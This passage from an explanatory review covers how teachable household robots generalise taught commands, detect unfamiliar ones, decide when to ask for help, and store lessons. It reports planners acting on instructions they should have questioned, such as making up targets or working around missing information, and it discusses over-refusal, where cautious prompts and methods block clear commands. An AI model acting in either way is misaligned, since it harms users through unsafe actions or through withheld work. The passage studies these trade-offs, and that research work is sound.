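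Slots in Vocal Sandbox can also hold objects that the robot hadn't learned at the time of the lesson. If the user says "grab the green toy car", the software maps "grab" to pickup, which takes an object, and infers that "green toy car" is an object it hasn't learned. It then prompts the user to click on the car in the camera image. Karamcheti and colleagues' system could use only the object names that its developers had listed in advance.

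Even when the function specifies the right object, the robot may not find it on the table. Grannen and colleagues tested this on camera images from their user study. Vocal Sandbox's vision model, which they had trained on 25 labelled images, picked a point close enough to the requested object 69% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo did so 16% of the time. Current vision models are much stronger, but generalising a command and locating the object remain separate problems. A "pack" function that works for any object will still pack the wrong one if the vision model mistakes the ball for the candy.

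Taught movements can also have slots. When a user guides the arm through a motion, Vocal Sandbox fits 32 weights to the shape of the path and leaves the destination and timing adjustable. For the Lego film, one of the researchers demonstrated only once how to pan around. "Pan around slowly" then produced a 30-frame movement, and "pan around quickly" an 8-frame one. Movements taught this way, running without further help, produced 43% of the film's 232 frames.

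Grannen and colleagues also ran a study in which eight people who weren't robotics experts each packed gift bags with three versions of the system. One allowed every kind of teaching, another allowed new functions but no lessons about objects, and the last allowed no teaching. Over 23 hours with the robot, the participants taught it 17 new high-level behaviours. With the full version, they spent 22.1% less time supervising the robot, and its skills failed 67.1% less often. They also preferred the full version for ease of use (by 20.6%), helpfulness (10.8%) and overall performance (13.9%). The abstract in the conference proceedings gives higher preference figures of 31.2%, 13.0% and 18.2%. These are probably left over from a draft, because they match the early project page and not the full paper.

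The study is good evidence that people can teach a robot arm while using it to get a job done, but it hardly tests generalisation. The robot's items were candy, Play-Doh and a toy car, all small enough for a gripper to lift and drop into a bag. "Pack" was never tested on an object that the robot shouldn't have packed. The fall in failures is also better evidence about lessons on finding objects than about generalisation, since the version that allowed only new functions had significantly more skill failures.

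### Washing a spoon, then a table

Karamcheti and colleagues describe a case that lifting can't handle. A user teaches the robot to "wash the spoon" and later says "wash the table". The commands have the same pattern, so the software puts Table in the slot, and the robot is supposed to pick up the table and put it in the sink. Applying a taught command to a case where its steps are wrong is called overgeneralisation. In their simulation the program would fail the executability check, but a real robot without such a check might start pulling at the table.

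The table is one of the safer cases because the plan fails at the second step. "Wash the laptop" is worse because the robot can lift a laptop and fit it in a large sink, so every step succeeds. A mug with a glued handle that comes off in water is harder still. The family only ever wipes it, but to the robot it looks like the other mugs, for which the taught steps are right.

### What each remedy would miss

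One remedy is to restrict what a slot accepts. Voxelurn already does this, since a slot for a number won't accept a colour. Vocal Sandbox's slots distinguish objects from locations, but a spoon and a table are both objects. A finer restriction needn't take much extra work, because the software could derive it from the steps. PICKUP applies only to things the robot can lift, and PUT with the sink as destination applies only to things that fit in the sink, so the slot in "wash" should inherit both requirements. That would rule out the table but not the laptop or the glued mug, since none of the primitives has a requirement about water damage.

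A manufacturer could label objects as washable, but somebody would then have to classify everything in the house for every kind of chore. Broad labels also hide differences in how to handle objects. *Ontology-Assisted Generalisation of Robot Action Execution Knowledge* (2021) describes a robot that learned to grasp five objects and then tried to apply what it had learned to others. The learned grasps worked reliably on some of the new objects but weren't sufficient in general, although putting objects away in a drawer carried over to most of them. A robot may therefore be unable to pick up some objects labelled "can be picked up".

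Preconditions check the state of the world before a step, such as whether the sink is empty or the tap is off. They would stop a robot from dropping a tomato into dirty dishwater if someone had included that condition. But they establish only that a step can go ahead, so the laptop would pass this check as well.

If a robot stores the goal of a command, such as making the table clean, it could use a cloth to achieve it, provided it has a wiping skill and can see dirt. But a goal inferred from one lesson can be too narrow. *Incremental Acquisition of Verb Hypothesis Space towards Physical World Interaction* (She and Chai, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns "fill" from a lesson at a sink. After the lesson, the cup contains water, is in the robot's grip, is in the sink, and is no longer on the table. If the software stores all four facts as the goal, the robot can't fill anything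 in a room without a sink.

She and Chai solve this by storing a family of possible goals. The software removes one fact at a time and runs a planner on the original scene with the shorter goal. If the planner produces exactly the same actions, the shorter goal stays in the family. Removing "has water" leads to a shorter plan, so the software rejects that version, but it can remove the facts about the sink and the table. When the user gives the command again, the software picks the goal that best suits the new situation, using weights it learned from earlier cases.

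This makes a command less tied to the room where the user taught it, but it doesn't stop the robot from washing a laptop. Comparing the scene before and after a lesson reveals only what changed. A spoon still works after washing, so a lesson with a spoon doesn't add the requirement that the object still work, and the robot would treat a rinsed laptop as a success.

A language model can supply much of what the lesson left out, such as the fact that people wipe tables and keep laptops away from water. A robot that queries a current model before filling a slot should therefore avoid both mistakes most of the time. However, this makes the robot's behaviour less predictable. A model that is allowed to replace the sink with a cloth when the object is a table might also drop a step that the user included on purpose, such as soaking the mugs.

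This trade-off appeared in an earlier experiment with adaptable steps. Burns, Manning and Li (2021), in *Neural Abstructions*, gave up lifting because changing the object can change the program that a command needs. Their users taught commands for altering houses in the video game Minecraft, and neural networks generated parts such as walls and roofs to suit each house. "Make the house taller", for instance, meant removing the roof, then building a huge wall and a large roof. All four participants in the main task agreed that their commands had transferred to a second house. Burns and colleagues nevertheless saw large differences in the quality of the results, and suggest that people disagreed about what counted as a successful transfer. Such differences may be acceptable in a game, but users will tolerate less variation from a robot in their own kitchen.

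A robot could use a record of past results to recognise when it is guessing. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), robots invent practice tasks and turn successful programs into reusable functions. A new function starts as "experimental" and becomes "verified" after repeated successes. But the label applies to the whole function, so "wash" could become verified after the robot cleans twenty mugs, even if it has never tried a laptop. The system also counts how often the robot has tried each skill with each object, and uses these counts to choose unfamiliar things to practise. A home robot could use them to decide when to be cautious, treating the first laptop as a new case even when "wash" has a perfect record. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) waits for sequences of steps to recur before turning them into skills, which gives the software more examples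 to compare but prevents it from learning a skill from a single lesson.

Only a person can supply the missing fact about the glued mug. *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017) describes a robot designed to ask which parts of a lesson matter. After a demonstration of boiling water in which the pot ends up on a heat pad, the robot asks whether it should always put the pot there. The user says it doesn't have to, and that one answer establishes that the heat pad isn't part of the command.

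The robot used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to learn when to ask questions. It earned 100 points for choosing a correct goal. It usually lost one point for a yes-or-no question if the answer was yes and two if it was no, while an open question such as "Which is the cup?" deducted 6.5. When the robot's perception was unreliable, what it learned through questions worked 48% to 145% better in new situations than what it learned with earlier methods. This large gain makes asking the most promising of these remedies for facts specific to one household.

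A robot can ask a specific question only about something included in its description of the scene. In She and Chai's work, the robot could ask about the heat pad because its description included where the pot was. If the description has no entry for glue, the robot can at most ask whether to wash a mug like the others. To catch the one with a glued handle, it would have to ask about every mug, and after a dozen questions most people would say yes without looking. It would be better for the robot to ask only about unfamiliar kinds of objects and actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. The owner would still have to mention the glued mug before the robot picks it up.

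## Recognising a command the robot has not been taught

Teaching can start only if the robot detects that a command is unfamiliar. In the simulated household of Karamcheti and colleagues, the teaching phase covers only commands that the software failed to interpret. If the software misinterprets "wash the coffee mug" as a known command, the robot acts on that interpretation, and the user has to correct the mistake without getting a chance to teach "wash".

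A wrong guess by a robot also does more harm than one in a text interface such as Voxelurn, where builders could reject a bad result on the screen. The robot may have dropped a mug before its user sees the mistake.

Software that decides whether to act can mistakenly act on a command it has misread or refuse one it knows. A needless refusal does less damage, but it wastes the user's time and may lead them to teach the robot something it can already do. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) also cites a user study by Horter and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

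Derner assigns penalty points to each mistake. Executing an unsafe instruction adds 20 points, an ambiguous one 5, and one the robot can't carry out 3. Refusing a clear instruction adds 4, and asking a needless question about it adds 1. These values are preferences rather than measurements, but they can be used to work out how sure a robot should be before it acts. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. The average penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, because Derner gives 2 points for asking about an unsafe instruction, in case the person insists. Executing has the lower average penalty only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction might be ambiguous but not unsafe, the threshold is about 83%.

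### A parser that can answer "not sure"

Karamcheti and colleagues built refusal into their semantic parser. The parser, which they call exemplar-based, stores example sentences with their programs and interprets a new sentence by finding the stored ones most like it. Its seed examples are the 44 example commands for the six primitives.

When the user types "wash the coffee mug", the software first replaces the object's name with a placeholder, giving "wash the \<object\>", and drops common words such as "the". It then looks up the remaining words in GloVe, a public table that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. A small neural network combines these lists and the words' positions into one list for the whole sentence, called the sentence's embedding, φ(f).

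To compare the new sentence f with a stored sentence f′, the software computes

```
p(f, f′) = σ( a · cos(φ(f), φ(f′)) + b )
```

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software learns the numbers a and b, which stretch and shift the similarity. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the two sentences have the same program. In training, the network learns from pairs of sentences to score a pair highly if the programs match.

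A fast approximate search finds the stored sentences nearest to the new one. If any lie within a set distance, the software returns their programs as candidates; otherwise it returns "not sure". When there are several candidates, a second network called the reranker uses the sentence, the programs and the state of the room to select one of the programs.

Karamcheti and colleagues used sentences held out of training to choose the distance threshold at which 90% of the programs returned were correct. They set a lower limit of 0.15 on the threshold so that the software wouldn't reject commands it matched with moderate confidence. But the held-out sentences all came from the seed examples, so the 90% measures how well the parser recognises requests such as "go to the mug". It is weak evidence of how well the parser recognises taught commands like "wash", although the same threshold applies to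 them.

After each task, the software retrains on everything this user has taught so far. Most pairs of sentences have different programs, so it repeats the matching pairs until they make up half of each training batch. It then rebuilds the store of embeddings and resets the threshold. Finally, it interprets all the stored sentences again and retrains the reranker, treating the program the robot executed as the right answer. All this took 28 to 63 seconds on a small rented server with no graphics processor, and the user could use the new command in the next task.

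The conventional network that turned "wash the coffee mug" into "open mug" was a sequence-to-sequence model, which generates a program one symbol at a time. This kind of model has no stored sentences to compare a new one with, so it tends to produce a program for any sentence. For their user study, Karamcheti and colleagues had to put a simple grammar in front of the model to keep people from getting stuck.

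The exemplar-based parser can detect unfamiliar wording, but not a familiar command with an unsuitable object. It removes the object before comparing sentences, so "wash the laptop" and "wash the mug" get the same embedding. Once the user has taught "wash", the laptop command is at distance zero from a stored sentence, and the parser can't return "not sure" however strict the threshold is.

### Moving the threshold

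An invented example shows how the threshold trades one error for the other. A robot has learned "wash the \<object\>", and its user gives it five new commands. In each case "wash" is the nearest stored command. With a = 10 and b = −7, the formula gives these probabilities:

| New command | Cosine similarity | Probability of same program | Is washing right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse the cup | 0.90 | 0.88 | Yes |
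| Clean the cup | 0.80 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Dust the radio | 0.75 | 0.62 | No |
| Get the cup spotless | 0.65 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Water the fern | 0.60 | 0.27 | No |

With a threshold of 0.8, the software rinses the cup but refuses two other commands it could have carried out. At 0.7 it also accepts "clean the cup", which leaves one needless refusal and no wrong actions. At 0.5 it also accepts "dust the radio" and wrongly puts the radio in the sink. It accepts "get the cup spotless" only if the user lowers the threshold to 0.3, where it still puts the radio in the sink.

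No threshold can accept every washing command and reject the dusting command, because the dusting command is closer to "wash" than one of the washing commands is. Only a better embedding could change that order. If these five commands were the held-out set, the 90% rule would put the threshold just above 0.62, where the software accepts two commands and is right about both. The rule counts mistakes only among accepted commands, so rejecting the command to get the cup spotless wouldn't count as one.

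### Planners that improvise

A language model usually produces a plan even for a command it hasn't been taught. In ProVox, the planner could sometimes work out how to put a cereal bar in a lunchbox before anyone had defined "pack". But Grannen and colleagues report that its first plan was unsatisfactory in most cases. The user had to notice when a plan was unsatisfactory, whereas the 2020 system identified the commands it needed to be taught.

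In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such planners hold back when they should. They took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, such as a request for a rubber duck when there was no duck. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner designed for robots, held back on 16.5%. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and 2.6% when several objects fitted the description.

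The researchers also sorted the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have held back but didn't. In 964 cases, the largest group, it picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 430 it made up a target. In 188 it made up for a missing sense by running a physical test, such as squeezing an object to learn something the camera couldn't show. Giving models in the GPT-5.4 family more time to reason made them hold back less often, and Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into finding workarounds.

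Much of this is habit that a prompt can change. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics held back 18.2% of the time with the ordinary prompt. Adding a policy on when to hold back and an example for each category raised the figure to 93.6%. The same change raised GPT-5.4 Mini's figure from 15.4% to 88.6%. Newer models may well hold back more often with the ordinary prompt.

However, every instruction in this benchmark was one that the robot should not carry out. A robot that refused everything would score 100%, so the results don't show how many good commands the cautious prompt would block. *VLN-NF* (2026) describes a similar problem in a navigation system, which could give up its search too early once it had a "not found" action. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) is better designed because it also tests robot policies on matching tasks that have nothing wrong with them, with and without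 a warning in the prompt. This can show whether the warning helps the robot tell bad commands from good ones or just makes it refuse more often.

How readily a language model acts on a request can also depend on the wording. Derner cites a benchmark by Pochampally in which a software agent's rate of acting varied by tens of percentage points across equivalent phrasings of a request. A robot with the same sensitivity might ask about "wash the mug" but carry out "clean the mug" without asking.

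### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for language-model planners. This statistical method returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least as often as the user has specified.

One example is the command "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are both on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. If the robot always took the most probable option, it would rely on those probabilities, which may be very inaccurate.

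To correct for this, the researchers collect calibration examples, which are similar situations where a person has marked the right option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, basic conformal prediction sorts the scores and takes the 341st smallest, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

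The guarantee comes from the order of the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 401 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 85% chance that it is no higher than the 341st, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even for a poor language model, though the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter version so that they could reuse one calibration set for many new situations.

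The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot's plans were right in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help in 81% to reach the same success rate. With GPT-3.5 and no physical robot, KnowNo still met the target but asked for help 86% of the time.

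The robot finished the task in only 76% of the kitchen trials, because a robot can choose the right plan and still grasp badly. The guarantee holds only if the user answers correctly and the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately.

### How lessons undermine the calibration

The ranking argument works only if new situations resemble the calibration examples. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their joint probability. A robot that learns from its user breaks this condition in several ways.

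Before anyone has taught the robot "wash", the right choice for "wash the coffee mug" may be "an option not listed here". After the lesson, the right choice is to call the new function, so any calibration example with that command is now labelled with the wrong answer. The prompt also lists one more function, which can change the probabilities the language model gives to unrelated options. Once "wash" works, people will probably stop dictating the separate steps, which were the commands the robot was calibrated on.

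Collecting a new set of examples after every lesson would be slow. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, and about four hours for tasks with several steps. They imagine a future robot collecting examples at home while its user tells it what each command meant. A household that gives 20 commands a day would take 20 days to produce 400 examples, and would probably teach the robot something new before then.

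Researchers using conformal prediction elsewhere in robotics have had the same problem. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that the guarantees don't strictly hold once the operator's behaviour, the surroundings or the hardware change, and recommends adaptive calibration or refitting. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the change comes from the system updating its own margins, and the method's calibration accounts for this.

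Another remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during use, as *CoCoNav* (2026) does for robots moving through crowds. It uses recent errors to correct the threshold and, under certain conditions, limits the long-run error rate. This suits navigation because the robot soon sees where each pedestrian went. A household robot may not find out that it misread a command unless its owner complains, and even with a low long-run error rate it could still make a damaging mistake, such as putting a radio in the sink.

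Derner tested how much a change of setting matters by calibrating several methods on 432 household instructions, then applying them unchanged to a factory cell, a delivery robot and a set of smart-home commands. One method asked a small language model ten times whether an instruction was clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and treated the votes as evidence. With one version of the Gemma 4 model, the vote was unanimously "clear" for 199 household test instructions, and 38 of those votes were wrong, so some caution made sense. In the factory and delivery settings, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, yet the robot would still have asked a question each time.

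Even after ten votes out of ten for "clear", the calibration left a probability of about 3.8% for each of the other three conditions. With Derner's penalty values, executing the instruction then lost 1.06 points on average, only slightly more than the 1.00 lost by asking. A very slightly different calibration would have made the robot act on every unanimous vote.

Derner's preferred method, CATWAY, adds separate ratings for ambiguity, impossibility and risk to the votes, which made it less fragile. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions, its average penalty for mistakes was 0.28 points, compared with 0.83 when the model simply chose between executing, asking and refusing. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simpler approach, and each decision required eleven answers from the model.

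A conformal method did as well as CATWAY in the factory and delivery settings, even though its guarantee no longer applied there. Losing the guarantee may therefore do little harm when the new cases are easy, as these were. Derner used small models and tested only their decisions on written instructions, without a moving robot. None of the tests involved a command that a user had just taught, so the extent to which teaching a command disrupts the calibration has not been measured.

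### Noticing that a skill is missing

The robot in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* also uses a threshold when it checks its skill library before acting. A language model turns a request for a sandwich into a list of skills, and the software counts each one as known only if its description has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that of a skill in the library. The researchers chose that figure through pilot tests. When the robot finds a match, it names the skill and asks the user whether it is the right one. If the user says no, or if nothing reaches 0.95, the robot asks for a demonstration.

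The user can prevent a wrong match by giving a short answer to the question. If the robot requests a demonstration it doesn't need, the user has to do much more work, steering the arm through the movement several times.

Sixteen people each asked for a sandwich that required a skill the robot lacked, either pouring pepper or spreading butter. With this method, the robot and its user finished 15 of the 16 sandwiches in the first session. A version that couldn't tell known skills from unknown ones finished none, which was almost inevitable because every sandwich needed a missing skill. A third version, which detected the missing skill and got a person to help each time, finished 13. The study therefore supports detecting missing skills, but it barely tests the 0.95 threshold because the library held only a few skills. A household robot might have to distinguish between "wipe", "scrub" and "polish".

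After noticing a gap, the robot has to ask for the information it lacks. If there are two bowls, it should ask which one, and if it can't find an object, it should ask where to look. When *OntoPlan* (2026) tested a planner with a request for a skateboard that didn't exist, the planner replied that neither living room on that floor had a skateboard and asked where else it might be. The robot should ask for a list of steps when it hasn't been taught a command, and for a demonstration when it lacks a movement.

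Most methods for deciding when to ask don't make all these distinctions. Derner's method treats a missing capability as a reason to refuse. That is sensible for a robot that can't learn, but a teachable robot would stop when the user should start teaching it. KnowNo comes closer because its choices include "option not listed here". If that is the right choice, the user supplies the correct action and the robot carries it out. But KnowNo has no way to store the answer as a new command, so the robot would have to ask again next time.

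## Updating the robot while it is in use

After a user teaches a command, the robot has to store the lesson in a memory of examples, a library of code, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. That choice determines whether the command works immediately or only the next day, and whether anyone can check what the robot learned. It also affects how likely a new lesson is to harm an existing skill, for example if learning to butter bread makes the robot worse at pouring pepper.

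### Examples, code and weights

A memory of examples pairs past commands with the actions the robot should take, like the stored sentences in Karamcheti and colleagues' parser. The mug lesson adds one entry. For a new command, the software reuses the program from a similar entry or gives a language model several entries as examples for writing a new program. Saving an entry leaves the old ones unchanged, but it can still change what the robot does. If a user teaches "clean the window" as wiping, "clean the glass" may match that entry better than the mug entry, and the robot would then wipe a drinking glass instead of rinsing it.

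A code library contains functions such as `wash(obj)`, which the robot's software can call by name. Adding a function is about as safe as adding an example. Removing or changing a function is riskier because other functions may call it.

Training a neural network on the mug lesson makes small changes to many weights, which also produce other behaviour. To undo the lesson, the owner would have to restore a copy of the network saved before it, which also erases everything the robot has learned since. Some systems avoid this by giving each lesson its own small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the software can remove separately.

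| Storage | When the lesson takes effect | Who can read it | How to undo it | Risk to older behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of examples | At once | Anyone | Delete the entry | Low, though a new entry can displace an old one in searches |
| Code library | At once, or after a test run | Anyone who reads code | Delete the function and repair whatever calls it | Low for a new function, higher for a changed one |
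| Network weights | After training, which takes from under a minute to several hours | Nobody | Restore an earlier copy or remove an adapter | High unless the training protects older skills |

Many systems combine these approaches. Karamcheti and colleagues' parser also retrained its networks on its examples, so deleting an example would not completely remove what it taught until the networks were trained again.

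### Adding functions to a code library

Vocal Sandbox adds a function for each new command. After a year in one household, its library might contain functions for packing a lunch bag, a gift bag and a suitcase that differ only in the destination. *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) describes LRLL, a system that merges similar lessons as it goes. It keeps a memory of examples and a code library, and gradually moves what it learns from the memory to the library.

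LRLL learns in cycles with a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. A teacher starts each cycle by providing a few demonstrations, each consisting of an instruction, the code that carries it out, and code that checks whether it worked. A language model then generates related tasks by changing details such as colours or by combining parts of the demonstrations. It writes programs for these tasks and tests them in a simulator, and LRLL saves the successful ones in memory.

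During the sleep phase, the software groups programs that have the same structure apart from their names and constants. The language model turns each group into a function whose arguments are the parts that varied. A simplified example looks like this:

```
put the red block in the blue bowl:
    pick("red block"); place("blue bowl")
put the green block in the white bowl:
    pick("green block"); place("white bowl")

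def put_in(item, container):
    """Put an item into a container."""
    pick(item)
    place(container)
```

LRLL adds `put_in` to the robot's interface by recording its name, its description and the other functions it uses. When a later task needs the function, LRLL puts it in an import line at the top of the language model's prompt, as it does with the original primitives. The model can then call it in new programs, including programs that become functions themselves. LRLL started with only the most basic primitives, which moved the arm to a position and opened or closed the gripper.

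LRLL then rewrites the teacher's demonstrations to use the new functions and repeats the wake phase with only those demonstrations in memory. If it fails at a task it managed before, it puts a rewritten version of that task's example back in memory. It discards the other examples because the new functions have made them unnecessary. This reduced the memory needed for the examples' embeddings by a factor of eight.

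### Finding the right function as the library grows

A language model can use a function only if the function is in its prompt. Including the whole library works when it is small, but Tziafas and Kasaei found that GPT-3.5 became unreliable as the prompt filled up. It ignored early examples in favour of recent ones and used variable names that didn't exist in the program it was writing. Current models can handle much longer prompts, so they would become unreliable only with a larger library, but a robot that learns for years still needs a way to choose which functions to include.

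LRLL compares the embedding of the user's request, q, with the embedding of each stored instruction, z. Taking the closest matches could fill the prompt with ten versions of the same task, so the software also penalises an example for resembling ones it has already chosen:

```
score(i) = λ · cos(zᵢ, q)
           − (1 − λ) · (largest cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) for any chosen example j)
```

The number λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose λ is 0.7. An example with a similarity of 0.9 to the request and 0.95 to an example already in the prompt scores 0.345. Another example, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, scores 0.47, so the software selects it instead. The selected examples also determine which functions the model sees, because the software imports the functions they use.

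Tziafas and Kasaei tested LRLL on 41 types of simulated table-top task, spread over four cycles of increasing difficulty. On kinds of instruction it had not seen, LRLL succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a language model with a fixed prompt to which the researchers added each cycle's demonstrations. On new combinations of tasks from different cycles, LRLL succeeded 88.1% of the time and the fixed-prompt model 65.1%.

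The wake phase mattered most. Without it, the language model had to write functions directly from the teacher's demonstrations, and success on new combinations fell to 51.3%, lower than with the fixed prompt. With one example of each task, the model usually wrote a function that did only what the example did. Practising variations in simulation may therefore help when a single lesson is ambiguous, although the user may not want every variation that the robot can carry out.

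LRLL also retained what it had learned. When the researchers repeated each cycle's combination tasks one cycle later, its success rates stayed at 100%, 80% and 94%. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the language model's weights never changed and the test went back only one cycle.

The larger difference between this experiment and home use is that the teacher was a program. Its lessons contained working code, including checks that read object positions directly from the simulator. In a home, a language model would need to write the code and its checks from a person's spoken explanation, and the robot would have to judge success through its cameras.

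### Letting the user test each function

*Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes LYRA, a system in which a person checks each new skill. The user describes a skill, such as stacking blocks, and a language model proposes a function name and arguments. Once the user approves these, the model sets up a simulated scene, writes the code and runs it while the user watches. The user can then accept the result, reject it or explain what is wrong, such as that all the blocks should form one tower. Meng and colleagues recommend starting with tasks of one to four primitives, because lessons longer than about six to eight steps go badly while the robot still has few skills.

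The user can later ask for a harder version, such as several towers sorted by colour. The model may write a new function that calls the old one, or add a branch to the old function so that the original code still runs in the original cases. The model is instructed to preserve what already works, and LYRA then repeats the earlier tasks to check that they still succeed. This regression testing catches damage only in situations the earlier tasks cover, so a user who tested `stack_blocks` only with four blocks wouldn't find out if the new version failed with five.

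LYRA retrieves the ten stored examples whose instructions are most similar to the request, and searches separately for relevant functions by their descriptions. These searches can miss a useful function if its description doesn't resemble the request, as with "stack blocks" and "build a house". The user can therefore give a hint by naming a skill that should help. If the robot still can't do part of the task, the user can pause and teach the missing part.

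Across several simulated benchmarks and a real Franka arm, LYRA succeeded 93% of the time, up to 27% more than the alternatives. It needed 42% fewer rounds of correction than systems in which a language model gave the feedback, and it could build a block house, which takes more than 20 primitives. Part of LYRA's advantage presumably comes from the person, whose judgement and hints the alternatives lacked. To give hints, users have to remember what they have taught. This was feasible with the 49 learned skills in one of the simulations, but would be harder in a family where four people have been teaching the robot for years.

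### Coaching a policy through an air fryer

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, found a way to teach a policy through language, even though a policy has no list of functions to extend. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about five billion weights, which the company trained on recordings with unusually detailed labels. A label might give the overall task, "clean the kitchen", the current step, "open the fridge door", and the speed and quality of the work. Because π0.7 learned to respond to the step as well as the task, a person can coach it by naming a new step whenever it is ready for one.

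Coaching works only if the policy follows the user's instructions. A policy trained on thousands of dirty tables may clear the next one in the usual way whatever the user says. To test for this, the researchers told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes. It did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had seen in training.

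Physical Intelligence then coached π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, emptying an air fryer, and toasting a bagel. These tasks could take up to five minutes, and the company had not collected robot recordings of them. When asked only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the model did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave it steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The earlier models performed very poorly even with coaching.

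The researchers used the record of several coached runs to train a high-level policy that could replace the coach. They fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 to predict the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the steps given so far. This network then issued the steps, and π0.7 carried them out. On five unfamiliar tasks, the pair performed about as well as π0.7 with a live human coach, and nobody had to steer the arm to record new movements.

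The coach gives the same information as a user who teaches by decomposition, but also shows when each step should begin. A stored list moves on to "put the sweet potato in the basket" once the software for the previous step reports that it has finished, whereas the high-level policy can detect that the drawer is still shut and repeat the instruction to open it. The disadvantage is that the lesson is stored in the network's weights, so the owner can read the coaching record but not what the policy learned from it.

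Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, compared with more than 90% for many tasks in the training data. The lower range covers more than the coached appliances, so it doesn't measure how much coaching helps. It does suggest that households should expect a robot to fail regularly at a newly taught chore.

It is also hard to say how new the air fryer was to π0.7. Physical Intelligence searched the model's training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. π0.7 had this data and still failed without a coach, so the result still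 shows that coaching helped, but it is weaker evidence about coaching on appliances that no robot has used.

A householder could not yet make this update at home. The company did the training itself, and even running the policy took a data-centre graphics processor. Four more generated images of upcoming steps, which improved the policy's performance. A home robot would probably have to send the coaching record to a remote server and wait for a new high-level policy.

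### A model as the coach

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human coach with a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B. All the tests were in simulation, without users, but the results show in detail how a policy responds to being told the next step.

The researchers studied two policies that were good at single skills. One succeeded in 79.2% of short tasks and the other in 86.2%. On longer tasks, both often completed part of the task and then stopped making progress, sometimes with the gripper already at the right object. They counted a policy as stalled if it finished no part of the task for 320 time steps. When they let stalled policies continue with the same command, 97% of the attempts made no further progress in the next 320 time steps.

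The researchers saved 500 of these stalled states and restarted each one with different instructions. Replacing the overall command with the correct next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. Rewording the overall command made little difference, so the improvement came mostly from the content of the new instruction. The vision-language model, which saw only the camera images, achieved 91% of the improvement from always naming the correct step.

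The 4.6-fold gain amounts to only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Most stalled policies stayed stalled even when given the exact next step. The results support Tao and colleagues' conclusion that the policies had the skill and lacked only the next step, but only for a minority of stalls. In the others, the policy may have been unable to perform the skill from that position.

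Naming the wrong step made the policy less likely to finish the task than leaving the original command in place. Naming the right step led to 4.6 times as many successes as naming the wrong one. A user who misjudges what the robot has already done can therefore make failure more likely by intervening.

Even a fairly good coach can lower a robot's success rate by interrupting it. When the vision-language model chose an instruction at every opportunity, the policy completed 28.7% of the runs it had failed on its own. But its overall success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, because the coach also redirected runs that were going well. These figures imply that the coached policy completed only about 57% of the runs it had completed alone, though some of the difference may be luck, since a policy can fail on a second attempt at the same task. A human coach should probably wait until the robot gets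 stuck before giving instructions.

Tao and colleagues solved this by using the coach only to collect training data. They ran the coached policy in 100 simulated scenes for each of 18 long tasks and kept the 694 successful runs. They then replaced every coaching instruction with the original command. A run coached with "pick up the croissant" and later "turn on the stove" became a training example for the full request to warm a croissant.

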